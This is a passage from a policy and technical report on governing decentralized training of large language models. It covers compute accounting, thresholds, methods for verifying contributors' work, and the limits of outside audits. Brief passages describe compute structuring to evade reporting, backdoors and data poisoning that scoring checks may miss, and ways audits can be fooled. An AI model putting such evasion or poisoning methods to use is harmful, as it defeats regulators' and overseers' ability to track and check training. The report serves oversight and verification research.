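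$D$ has to be the number of tokens the chips processed, which can differ a lot from the size of the corpus. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens. In Covenant-72B, contributors' shares of the data could overlap, so two of them sometimes trained on the same page. Both passes belong in the total, but someone who knew only how much distinct text the coordinator had handed out would miss the duplicates.

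The formula is also meant for dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. FlexOlmo, a mixture of experts, uses only 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters for each token. Putting 37 billion into the formula would give nearly twice the right answer.

### Counting from the chips

The other method estimates compute from the hardware alone. It multiplies the number of chips $N$, the time $L$ in seconds for which they ran, their peak speed $H$ in FLOP per second, and their utilization $U$, the average fraction of that peak they achieved. The Commission applies it to a model that took 370,000 hours of processor time on NVIDIA H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission estimates $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

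When training takes place at several sites, somebody has to do this calculation for each site $i$ and add up the results:

$$C = \sum_i N_i \cdot L_i \cdot H_i \cdot U_i$$

A company that runs all the sites can calculate the total compute from its own logs. In a decentralized run, the four numbers for each site belong to a different contributor, and they change whenever somebody joins, leaves or swaps hardware. $H$ also depends on the numerical precision set in each contributor's software, because the Commission counts every operation equally, but a modern chip can perform about twice as many per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

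Compute can still be estimated from hardware use for Covenant-72B. Each accepted pseudo-gradient covered almost 12 million tokens, so training on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 93,000 of them. Each took 20 minutes on at least eight B200 processors, which makes about 249,000 processor-hours. NVIDIA rates the B200 at roughly $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At the 50% utilization that the Commission assumes in its examples, the total would be about $10^{24}$ FLOP, more than twice the figure from the formula. The two methods agree only if the chips averaged about 24% of their peak. Lidin and colleagues also mention that some participants contributed more than eight processors, which would make the true utilization even lower. Determining the actual figure would require the contributors' own logs.

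Epoch AI appears to have run into a similar problem. In December 2025 it put the effective throughput of the network that trained Covenant-72B at $9 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per second. At that speed the run would have taken about six days, but with 17 accepted contributions per 21-minute round, 1.1 trillion tokens take about 80 days. Epoch AI's figure may reflect the chips' peak speed, or the network may have been doing other work too. Either way, an outsider who relied on the figure would overestimate the compute used for this model more than tenfold.

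The formula estimates the total better, but the hardware count can be a useful check on it. If a company's chips could have done three times the work that its declared model needed, an investigator would want to know what else the chips were used for. When one company trains a model, it holds the records for both calculations. In a decentralized run, the coordinator has the figures for the model and each contributor has the figures for its own chips, so dozens of parties would have to cooperate to compare the two.

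### Work the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the training that went into the finished model. In Covenant-72B, about 24 contributors submitted work in an average round, and the validator used about 17 submissions. If the 1.1 trillion tokens are those behind the accepted updates, and every rejected contributor also ran its 30 steps, the network used about $6.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP instead of $4.75 \times 10^{23}$. The rejected work alone would have been enough to train INTELLECT-1 three times. The real figure was probably lower, since the validator rejected some submissions on suspicion of copying, which takes hardly any compute.

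Whether rejected work counts under EU law depends on the threshold. For the $10^{23}$ threshold, the Commission counts only compute that contributed directly to updating the parameters, which excludes rejected updates because they changed no parameters. For the $10^{25}$ threshold, it counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex does not mention rejected updates, and its examples support both answers. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic text and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed the other 90 to find the best 10. By the same reasoning, all 24 submissions would count, because they were needed to find the best 17. But failed experiments do not count, and an update from a faulty machine closely resembles one. For Covenant-72B, the difference is up to 44%, which exceeds the permitted margin of error. It has no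 practical effect yet, because both totals fall between the two thresholds.

The compute the validator spent scoring submissions is another borderline case. The annex exempts purely diagnostic evaluations, but these scores determined what went into the model.

With reinforcement learning, the formula misses most of the compute. In INTELLECT-2, generating text took four times as much compute as training, so counting the training alone would cover about a fifth of the total. Assuming the usual 50% utilization would make the hardware method overstate the total. Epoch AI explains that chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so they perform fewer operations per hour than chips used for training.

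The Commission's cumulative total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, even for text that is later discarded, provided that the text is not public. It leaves out the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Oddly, a developer that trains on the reasoning traces published by the decentralized project SYNTHETIC-2 can therefore leave out the compute used to generate them, while a company that generates the same text and keeps it private has to count all of it.

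The Commission also counts the training compute of any existing model whose parameters the developer builds on or averages into the new one. This rule seems to fit low-communication training well, since the compute used to train each accepted copy would count. It is harder to apply to INTELLECT-2, which started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. A full count would have to include Alibaba's compute, and Prime Intellect would have to rely on whatever Alibaba discloses about it.

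The formula does not include energy. The AI Act requires many developers to cover energy consumption as well as computational resources in their technical documentation, and two contributors who perform the same number of operations can use quite different amounts of electricity, depending on the age of their chips, their cooling, and how long the machines sit idle between rounds. A coordinator would need meter readings, or at least hardware specifications, from every participant.

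The formula also doesn't show where the chips were or who owned them. Covenant-72B's public identifiers are little help, since one person can register several and the holder doesn't have to own the hardware. A set of eight B200s is expensive, so at least one contributor probably rented theirs.

### What a cloud company can see

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company has records of how many it rented, for how long, and who paid. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can oversee AI through its hardware. They point out that cloud companies also collect data on how heavily clients use the machines and how much network traffic they generate.

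Suppose one developer trains a model on chips from three cloud companies. Each company can use the hardware method to estimate the compute on its own machines, but would not ordinarily know the model's size, the number of tokens, or whether the same client is running similar jobs elsewhere. A company that supplied a third of the chips would estimate about a third of the total compute without being able to tell what share that was. Only the developer has all of this information, because it chose the model, pays all three bills and collects the results. A regulator that relied on reports from cloud companies would have to combine their partial estimates to get the total.

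A developer can divide a training run so that no single site reaches a reporting threshold, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. They think cloud companies might detect it from how much data a group of machines exchanges and which addresses it communicates with, but that this will be hard unless the companies share information. Heim and Pilz suggest a government program for such sharing. In mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on identifying customers and monitoring workloads was progressing too slowly to deal with the risk.

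When a decentralized run uses rented chips, it is even harder to establish how much compute was used and whose it was. The cloud company knows the name on the account but may not know that the machines are helping to train a shared model. The coordinator knows which identifier submitted each update but may not know the name behind it. Matching their records would reveal a lot about who supplied the compute, but the two have no particular reason to talk to each other. If a contributor uses its own machines, there may be no cloud company to ask.

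### Is compute still a useful yardstick?

Some critics doubt that regulators should count FLOP at all. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that thresholds create a dilemma for lawmakers even when all training takes place in one building. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies, and lawmakers will have to raise it to spare them. But developers also learn to get more out of the same compute, so a higher threshold exempts increasingly capable models. Ball's example is GPT-4, which he describes as having 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months after its release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks.

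Ball also argues that training across many sites makes a developer's total compute less visible to the state. He doesn't expect the leading American companies to hide anything, but worries that somebody else might. When he wrote, he said nobody yet knew whether developers could split a run between data centers with different owners. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B have since shown that they can, at least for models well below the frontier.

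Heim and Pilz think the worry is exaggerated. They told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could deliver the compute for a frontier model, even across several locations, so a government could simply track those companies' chip purchases. They add that frontier-scale sites would be too large to hide, and that laying fiber-optic cable to connect them would be conspicuous. The point about cables looks weaker now, because Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged their updates over ordinary internet connections. The point about ownership holds up better, since low-communication methods don't make chips more plentiful, but it applies only to frontier models. Chip purchases reveal very little about who could train a smaller one. The article also warns that reinforcement learning, which needs less communication between chips, could make oversight harder.

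Kryś and colleagues are closer to Heim and Pilz. They argue that the new methods change how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need, so export controls on chips will still matter. Decentralized runs need somewhat more compute to reach the same quality, so a fixed compute threshold is, if anything, slightly stricter on them than on runs at a single laboratory.

At the pace it kept up for Covenant-72B, the network would need nearly five years to reach the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold. But if the compute used in decentralized runs kept growing twentyfold a year, as Epoch AI found it had since 2020, a run of that size could come about a year after Covenant-72B, and one above $10^{26}$ FLOP in under two years. Epoch AI concludes that such projects limit which models regulation can reach, insofar as enforcement relies on training happening in large data centers.

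The most serious recent challenge to thresholds came from a conventional laboratory, Anthropic. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. California's threshold also counts this training, so most of the 2026 Claude models seem to fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model.

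The poster took this as bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than $10^{26}$, and that the important question is how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. That is fair, but the disclosure still bears out Ball's dilemma. To catch these models, California would have to lower its threshold, which would bring in more small developers and move the threshold closer to the amount of compute a network of strangers can assemble. The EU has more flexibility because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can also designate a model below it based on the model's capabilities.

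A laboratory can use a lot of compute even if the total for each model is modest. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You. Some of this pays for research experiments and serving customers, which the formula for a single model leaves out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate their compute. It is hard to imagine an equivalent for a permissionless network, because its contributors decide what their chips do between rounds.

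Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories agree on limits partly in terms of pretraining loss, a model's loss before reinforcement learning begins. This would suit open decentralized runs fairly well, because anyone can download Covenant-72B's pretraining checkpoints and measure their loss on a chosen text without records from any contributor. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the part of training that volunteers can most easily help with.

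## Which claims about a training run can be checked technically?

Much of what a coordinator knows about a decentralized run comes from the contributors' own reports. Engineers have found ways to test some of these reports, which require anywhere from about 1% extra computing to ten thousand times the original work. The important claims for provenance are that an update came from particular data, that a contributor is a particular person, and that the data was lawful to use. Nearly all the engineering effort has gone into checking the first claim.

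### Scoring each contribution

Covenant-72B's validator used a system called Gauntlet, which judges an update by how much it improves the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe the method and an earlier run in which they used it to train a model of 1.2 billion parameters. The validator can download any contributor's pseudo-gradient $\Delta$. It measures the shared model's loss $L$ on a small sample of text $D$, applies a fraction of the pseudo-gradient, and measures the loss again:

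$$\text{score}(\Delta, D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta \Delta, D)$$

The fraction $\beta$ is smaller than the step size the network uses for the average of all contributors' updates, because a single update is noisier than the average. The validator does this calculation once on the contributor's assigned text and once on random text from the training data.

Suppose the shared model has a loss of 2.500 on every sample. Contributor A's update lowers the loss to 2.496 on random text and 2.493 on A's assigned text, so its scores are 0.004 and 0.007. A gets a mark of +1 because the update helps more on the assigned text, as it should if A trained on it. Contributor B uploads a copy of A's update, which also scores 0.004 on random text. But B was assigned different text, and the copy helps no more there than on random text, so B's mark is +1 in some rounds and −1 in others, more or less by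 chance.

The validator keeps a running average of these marks, $\mu$:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \gamma \, \mu_{\text{old}} + (1-\gamma) \times (\pm 1)$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9, A's average rises from 0 to 0.1 after one test and to 0.65 after ten, while B's stays near 0. The scores on random text go into OpenSkill, a ranking system built for multiplayer games that turns the order of finish in each round into a long-term rating. Lidin and colleagues rank contributors because the raw scores fluctuate from round to round, even for someone who changes nothing. A contributor's final score is the average, $\mu$, times the rating. If A and B both had a rating of 25, A would have about 16 points after ten tests and B would have almost none.

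Testing an update this way takes some computing, so the validator also runs checks that need less computing on a larger group of contributors. It looks for late, missing or malformed files, and compares a few parameters from each contributor's model with its own to see whether the contributor has fallen behind. Each failed check cuts $\mu$ by a quarter.

Gauntlet rewards useful work, whether or not the contributor followed instructions. Lidin and colleagues wanted contributors to compete, so they let them process extra data and adjust their own settings. As a result, they couldn't measure how much data each contributor used in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, and could only estimate the total at between 100 and 200 billion tokens. The formula for training compute uses this total, so the coordinator's own estimate of compute for this run is uncertain by a factor of two.

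Validators also scored only five contributors a round, while the network averaged updates from 15, so at least ten of those updates were accepted based on their contributors' past scores and the quick checks. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor can send one bad update before its score falls, and that the scoring may miss some malicious behavior altogether. It might miss, for example, a backdoor that leaves the loss on ordinary text unchanged.

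Contributors and outsiders also have to trust the validator to some extent. In the earlier run, the validator with the largest stake (tokens it had deposited as security) supplied the list of updates to use. However, anyone who saved the checkpoint, the update and the text could repeat the validator's calculations.

### Doing the work again

The most direct way to check a calculation is to repeat it, but repeating a whole training run takes as much computation as the original. Refereed delegation, an idea from cryptography, spares the person judging the result almost all of this work. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to machine learning for the company Gensyn.

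A client gives the same training job to two trainers and accepts the result if they return identical models. If the models differ, a referee, who may be the client, looks for the first training step on which the trainers disagree. Each trainer saves checkpoints during training and computes a hash of each one, a short string that changes if anything in the checkpoint changes. The referee can then compare two large checkpoints by comparing their hashes.

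Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and each trainer sends 20 evenly spaced hashes. The hashes match up to step 3,200 and differ at step 3,600. Both trainers redo those 400 steps, sending a hash every 20 steps, and the referee finds that the hashes match at step 3,460 and differ at step 3,480. The trainers redo those 20 steps and send a hash after each one. These match at step 3,471 and differ at step 3,472. Each trainer has repeated only about 5% of the job, and the referee has not trained anything.

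The referee may still be unable to run a single training step on a large model. The trainers therefore send hashes for each operation (such as a matrix multiplication) within step 3,472, and the referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. If the trainers started this operation with the same inputs and got different outputs, the referee performs it and sees who was wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

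The client is sure to get the right result if at least one of the two trainers is honest. If both cheat in the same way, comparing their results won't reveal it.

The method also requires honest trainers to get exactly the same numbers, and on ordinary chips they often don't. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different chips divide long sums among their processing units in different ways, so two honest trainers can easily produce different hashes.

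Arun and colleagues get around this with RepOps, a software library that makes every chip add in the same order. With RepOps, training a model of about a billion parameters took 67% longer on an NVIDIA A100, a data-center chip, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Because two trainers have to do the job, the total chip time on A100s is about 3.3 times that of ordinary training. RepOps also worked only with 32-bit numbers and on one chip at a time, while every Covenant-72B contributor was expected to have at least eight chips.

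Another solution is to allow for small differences. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, consider a company that pays a provider to fine-tune a model. They first run the declared training procedure on different chips to learn how far the gradients diverge when the procedure is followed. The provider then fine-tunes the model, saves checkpoints at intervals and records their hashes on a blockchain. After the hashes are recorded, a random draw determines which intervals a committee will replay. If the committee's gradients differ from the provider's by more than the difference in chips would explain, the provider loses a deposit.

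The method required 14.3% more computation, not counting the initial calibration. The test wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest work in any setting, and none of the attacks that Su and colleagues tried succeeded, including one in which the attacker knew the tolerance and tried to stay within it. But the method assumes that a majority of the committee is honest, and it doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's internal state. The provider also has to show the committee the training data for any interval the committee replays, which rules out most of the hospitals and banks that might join a federated run.

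Replaying one round of Covenant-72B takes only 30 steps from a shared model, but it also requires the contributor's error-feedback buffer and its optimizer's running averages, which stay on the contributor's machines. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these total about 860 gigabytes and would take more than 17 hours to upload at 110 megabits a second. A coordinator could ask for them in an occasional audit, but not after every 20 minutes of training.

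### Fingerprints of intermediate results

When contributors generate text, checking their work takes much less computation. A model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once, so a validator can check an answer far faster than a contributor can produce it. INTELLECT-2 relied on this when it used TOPLOC, a method from Prime Intellect that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues explain in detail in *TOPLOC* (2025).

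Before choosing each token, the model computes a long list of numbers called its final activations. Every 32 tokens, the contributor's software takes the 128 largest of these, along with their positions in the list, and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares its activations with the fingerprint. TOPLOC uses the largest values because rounding errors mostly affect the small ones.

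This comparison also needs a tolerance. In the usual 16-bit arithmetic, the validator accepts a fingerprint if at most 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, roughly their order of magnitude, and the remaining digits are close enough. The test made no mistakes in experiments by Ong and colleagues. Honest work produced at most 28 exponent mismatches when they varied the chips and software. Secretly changing the prompt, even by only a few words, produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125.

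Jaghouar and colleagues report that making the fingerprints slowed INTELLECT-2's contributors by about 1%. Validators checked a random sample of the submitted work, usually within a minute. If they rejected a file, the system penalized and expelled the machine that submitted it.

A valid fingerprint shows that a particular version of the model processed the text, but not that it generated the text, since a contributor could run the right model over text from a model that needs less computing. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also checked the probability the model assigned to each token, and whether contributors had cut answers short to save computing. Ong and colleagues add that TOPLOC may miss slight changes to a model or prompt, and that it can barely distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic.

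TOPLOC also covers only the volunteers' part of the work. Prime Intellect ran the validators and the training cluster itself, and INTELLECT-2's design treats both as trusted. An outsider can't use the fingerprints to check whether the company trained only on accepted answers.

### Proving which data went in

Research on proving what data a model was trained on began with centralized laboratories, whose regulators might want to verify their training runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that a developer save its training code, the exact sequence of data batches and regular snapshots of the model. The developer would give an inspector hashes of these files. A sealed computing cluster that both sides trust would run the checks without revealing the files.

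*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier of which data produced a model. In the paper's version, the trainer commits to a random seed before training, which makes it harder to invent a false history afterwards. The verifier then tests snapshots of the model saved during training. Models briefly overfit to data they have just been trained on, so a snapshot should predict the batches reported as most recent unusually well. If it doesn't, the trainer's account is probably false.

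These checks caught every attack known from earlier research, but they have a serious gap. Overfitting to the declared data shows that the trainer used it, but not whether the trainer also used other data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the method detected added data poorly, which is the main worry with poisoning. The method also failed at least one of Su and colleagues' tests, as did other older methods.

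Traces of the training order can also be used to test whether one model was developed independently of another. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests in which someone who knows the order in which the original model saw its data looks for signs of that order in the suspected descendant. The tests are rather expensive, but a developer can run them with only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A coordinator like Covenant-72B's would know the order it assigned, which may not be quite the order its contributors used.

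Liu and Sharma's own system, Witnesses, records every update as it happens. Each record contains a hash of the data batch and fingerprints of the parameters and optimizer state before and after the update. The fingerprints taken after one update must match those taken before the next, so the trainer can't insert an extra update between them unnoticed. The software also repeats randomly chosen updates and compares the results. Hashing every parameter at every step would be slow, so the parameter fingerprint is a much smaller set of numbers, calculated by combining the entries of each matrix in fixed proportions. To change the model without changing these numbers, a trainer would have to alter a great many parameters at once, which makes the change easier to catch.

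The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters. Training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory, and a verifier could check the finished certificate on a single processor core. The certificate can help show that a certain document was or was not in the training data, which matters to publishers and to people who have asked for their data to be removed.

Liu and Sharma had the software repeat only 1% of updates. If it repeats each update with probability $p$ and the trainer has tampered with $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

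$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

assuming that repeating a tampered update always exposes it. If a trainer hid 250 poisoned documents, as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, in 250 separate updates, a 1% check would catch at least one of them with a probability of 92%. A single tampered update would escape 99 times out of 100. The near-certain detection that Liu and Sharma report is for tampering spread evenly over a run, so it shouldn't be taken as a guarantee against rare, isolated changes.

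A more basic concern is that the checking software runs on the trainer's own machine. The practical version works only if the trainer cannot alter or imitate an obfuscated program that signs the records, and Liu and Sharma acknowledge that this is an engineering assumption. It is probably good enough for their immediate purpose, a public leaderboard for researchers, but it is less convincing when the trainer could make money from cheating.

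Their experiments had one trainer per model. In a run like Covenant-72B, each contributor could in principle produce a certificate for its 30 steps, starting from a shared model whose fingerprint anyone can check. The coordinator would then have to combine the certificates of about 17 contributors in every round, and decide how to handle a good update that came without a certificate.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

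A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the trainer's machine, a committee or a second trainer. It is a short mathematical proof that a calculation is correct, and a verifier can check it without seeing the private inputs or repeating the work. To prove that it trained a model honestly, a trainer first publishes a commitment, which is a value that fixes its data and parameters without revealing them. Its software then translates the training into a huge system of equations and produces a proof that the committed data and parameters satisfy every equation.

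Cryptographic proofs would suit federated learning well. A hospital could prove that its update came from a fixed set of records without showing them to anyone. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how an auditor could then ask questions about the hidden data. The hospital would compute each answer privately and attach another proof that it was correct. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that a system called ZkAudit works similarly.

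Proving a training run takes much more computation than proving a single answer from a finished model, because training is a long chain of steps that depend on one another. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), early work dealt with logistic regression, a simple statistical technique, before researchers moved on to neural networks. One of the faster systems, zkDL, can prove a training update in under a second, but for a network with only 10 million parameters, while Covenant-72B has 7,200 times as many. Another system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

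Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation being proved. Covenant-72B's training took about 80 days, so at that rate the same network would need about 2,200 years to prove the run. Fine-tuning is a more realistic target because it takes far fewer steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) pursues this with proofs that also cover data provenance.

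*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) presents a much faster system, which proves how well a finished model performs on a test. The name "proof of training" is misleading, because the proof doesn't cover the training. The trainer commits to the model's parameters before the auditor chooses a test text, so the trainer can't adapt the model to the test. The trainer then proves the model's loss on that text. The reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. These times cover the model's main operations, measured separately.

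Such a proof could be valuable to someone who has to assess a closed laboratory's model without access to it. It adds very little for a model with published parameters, like Covenant-72B, because anyone can download the model and run the test. In either case, a good score does not show what data the model was trained on.

Some researchers are more hopeful about proving the training itself. Liu and Sharma cite *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a paper that Peigné, Nguyen and Wang published in June 2026. But the full training proofs described here have been demonstrated only at sizes far below Covenant-72B, and even further below the frontier, so no coordinator could rely on them now.

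### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can report on what they are running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, along with a trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed area that Flower recommends for averaging updates. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with the key. Anyone with the manufacturer's public certificate can check the signature. If the program also reports hashes of its data and results, the coordinator has good evidence that approved training software turned a particular shard into a particular update.

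With attestation from trusted hardware, the contributor doesn't have to repeat any work, and training can run much closer to normal speed than with a zero-knowledge proof. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Su and colleagues consider attestation important but incomplete, because recent research shows that AI programs in trusted hardware can still be exposed to weaknesses in the chip or the machine around it.

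The risk is greater in a permissionless run than in a company's data center, because someone with a reason to cheat may own the machine and have unlimited private access to it. Requiring suitable chips would also exclude some contributors.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways hardware could support regulation, from ready for use to speculative. Cryptographic proof of training and on-chip meters that count operations are among the least mature, but also among the most useful for verifying a treaty. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that could in principle show how much compute each contributor used. But NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against deliberate cheating. Purpose-built security circuits could take up less than 1% of the chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure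 meters, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

Ansari thinks it would be enough for tampering to leave visible traces, as in the inspection of nuclear sites, even if the hardware isn't tamper-proof. That seems sensible for a few large data centers, but an inspector can't look for traces on a machine whose owner and location are unknown.

### Signed and blockchain logs

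A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular file. A blockchain adds a public date and makes later changes very hard to hide. *SoK* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI, explains that projects can publish hashes of datasets and models on a ledger to prove that the datasets and models existed at a particular time. This takes little storage because the ledger holds only the hash, and anyone with the original file can check that it matches.

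Decentralized projects already keep logs of this kind. INTELLECT-2's ledger lists the owner of the run and the machines that contributed, each with an address used to sign its messages. With Gauntlet, validators post contributors' scores on Bittensor, and contributors post the credentials that others need to download their updates. The updates are too large for the ledger. Lidin and colleagues kept Covenant-72B's updates in the contributors' own storage accounts, and if an owner deletes a file, it can't be recovered from the ledger.

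A fixed record also makes other checks more reliable. OVIG depends on one because a provider could otherwise rewrite its checkpoints after learning which intervals the committee would replay, correcting only those intervals.

An unchangeable ledger can prove who signed a statement (or at least with which key), when they signed it, and that nobody has edited it since. Wang and colleagues claim too much when they write that such a ledger lets people trace every step of a model's development and verify where its data came from. If a contributor signed a statement that it trained on shard 512 when it had used something else, the ledger would preserve the false statement. Checking whether the statement is true requires one of the other methods.

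### Names and permissions

A signature also doesn't show who holds the key. According to Bittensor's white paper, quoted in *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), the people who supply computing to the network "can exist globally and anonymously". Gauntlet's developers present it as an advantage that anyone can contribute without being identified. Even attestation identifies only the chip, which can be sold, rented or stolen.

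Linking a key to a person requires an institution that checks documents, such as a bank or an identity service. Cloud companies could do this for contributors who rent chips from them, and Ansari expects such checks to be feasible soon. The organizers of a whitelisted run can ask for names before they admit anyone.

Whether the data was used lawfully is even harder to check technically, because it depends on facts outside the computer. The same article may be lawful to use for a developer with a license and unlawful for one without, even though their files have identical hashes. A developer can put a license on a ledger to prove that it existed on a certain date, but this doesn't prove that whoever granted it owned the text. Technical checks can still help establish which data was used. If a newspaper could prove that its articles were in the training data, it would only have to argue in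 court about permission.

The table sets these three claims against the methods.

| Method | This update came from this data | This contributor is this person | This data was lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet's scoring | Suggestive: the update helps more on the assigned text | No | No |
| Recomputation (Verde, OVIG) | Yes, for the steps someone repeats, within any tolerance | No | No |
| TOPLOC | No: it links generated text to a model | No | No |
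| Witnesses | Very likely, if tampering was widespread and the trainer can't alter the software | No | No, but it can help show whether a known document was used |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Yes, but so far only for very small models | No | No, but it can answer questions about hidden data |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, if the chip and the software are secure | No: it identifies a chip | No |
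| Signed or blockchain log | No: it preserves what the contributor declared | No: it identifies a key | No, but it can date a license |

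## What can an outside auditor still establish?

A technical check can confirm a single claim, such as which data produced an update, but an auditor has to judge a developer's whole account of a model, using records, interviews and tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders could do this at the leading AI companies. Miles Brundage of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI, led the work. The plan assumes a company that can hand over its logs and make its staff available, but a decentralized run may have only a small coordinating team and dozens of contributors who have no obligation to an auditor.

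### The steps of an audit

Suppose a developer states that it trained a model on one public corpus, using $10^{24}$ FLOP. An auditor would probably start with documents such as the model description, the list of data sources, the training plan and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The auditor can then compare the declared compute with the logs, which record what each chip was doing and when. Ansari found that the EU, the UK and the US all lacked an independent way to verify the compute figures that developers report, so even this simple comparison would be an improvement.

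Next, the auditor interviews engineers, who can explain how they actually did the work, including late changes that nobody wrote down. The auditor may also ask for saved checkpoints, to see when a particular ability or fault appeared. The auditor can repeat a short stretch of training from a checkpoint, using the code and the training text that came next, and compare the result with the following checkpoint. Finally, the auditor tests the finished model, for example by asking it questions, trying to provoke harmful answers, or fine-tuning it to find out what it can do without its safeguards.

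Anyone who can use the finished model can test it, and the results don't depend on its provenance. A partial rerun of training depends on provenance most, because it requires the exact data, the order in which it was used, and the saved state of the training software. Logs are part of the provenance. Documents are easy to read without provenance but hard to verify, and an auditor can interview only people who can be identified.

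Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much an outsider can rely on the result. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | Evidence about training | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Mainly the company's written statements | Undisclosed runs, gaps between paper and practice, any deliberate concealment |
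| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs and training data, compute records, interviews | Problems outside the samples, hidden runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Full training data, detailed logs backed by cryptographic proofs, continuous monitoring | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring system |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, surprise inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

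In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They judged the two higher levels not yet feasible. Those levels depend on complete training records, which a decentralized run scatters among its contributors.

The plan covers only models within about a year of the state of the art, which leaves out Covenant-72B and its predecessors. Cost would be a problem even if it covered them, because an AAL-2 audit of Covenant-72B could cost as much as the training itself. The training took roughly a quarter of a million processor-hours, or about a million dollars if a B200 rents for four dollars an hour.

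### What testing misses

Decentralization leaves testing largely intact, but an auditor who tests a model without examining its history can describe the model accurately and still misjudge the risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning a conclusion about the whole drawn from a part. A company may have dozens of versions of a model, and the auditor may see only the safest one. The same model can also become more dangerous after the audit if somebody relaxes a filter or gives it access to new tools. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and a company that protects its public service well may leave its training systems open to theft or sabotage.

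No company controls which versions of an openly released model exist. Anyone can download Covenant-72B, retrain it and offer the result as a service, so a favorable test of the original file is weak evidence about the versions people use.

Testing is also poor at finding faults that appear only under special conditions. If a backdoor is triggered by two tokens from a vocabulary of 262,144, there are nearly 69 billion possible triggers, too many to try one by one. If the auditor has the training text, searching it for strange repeated phrases is much more promising. The auditor also needs the training data to interpret ordinary test scores, because a high score may mean either that the model has learned the subject or that the exam questions were in its training data. No test of the model can show whether a writer agreed to let an article be used for training.

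### Who can open the records

The same audit would require quite different permissions in the five main arrangements for training a model.

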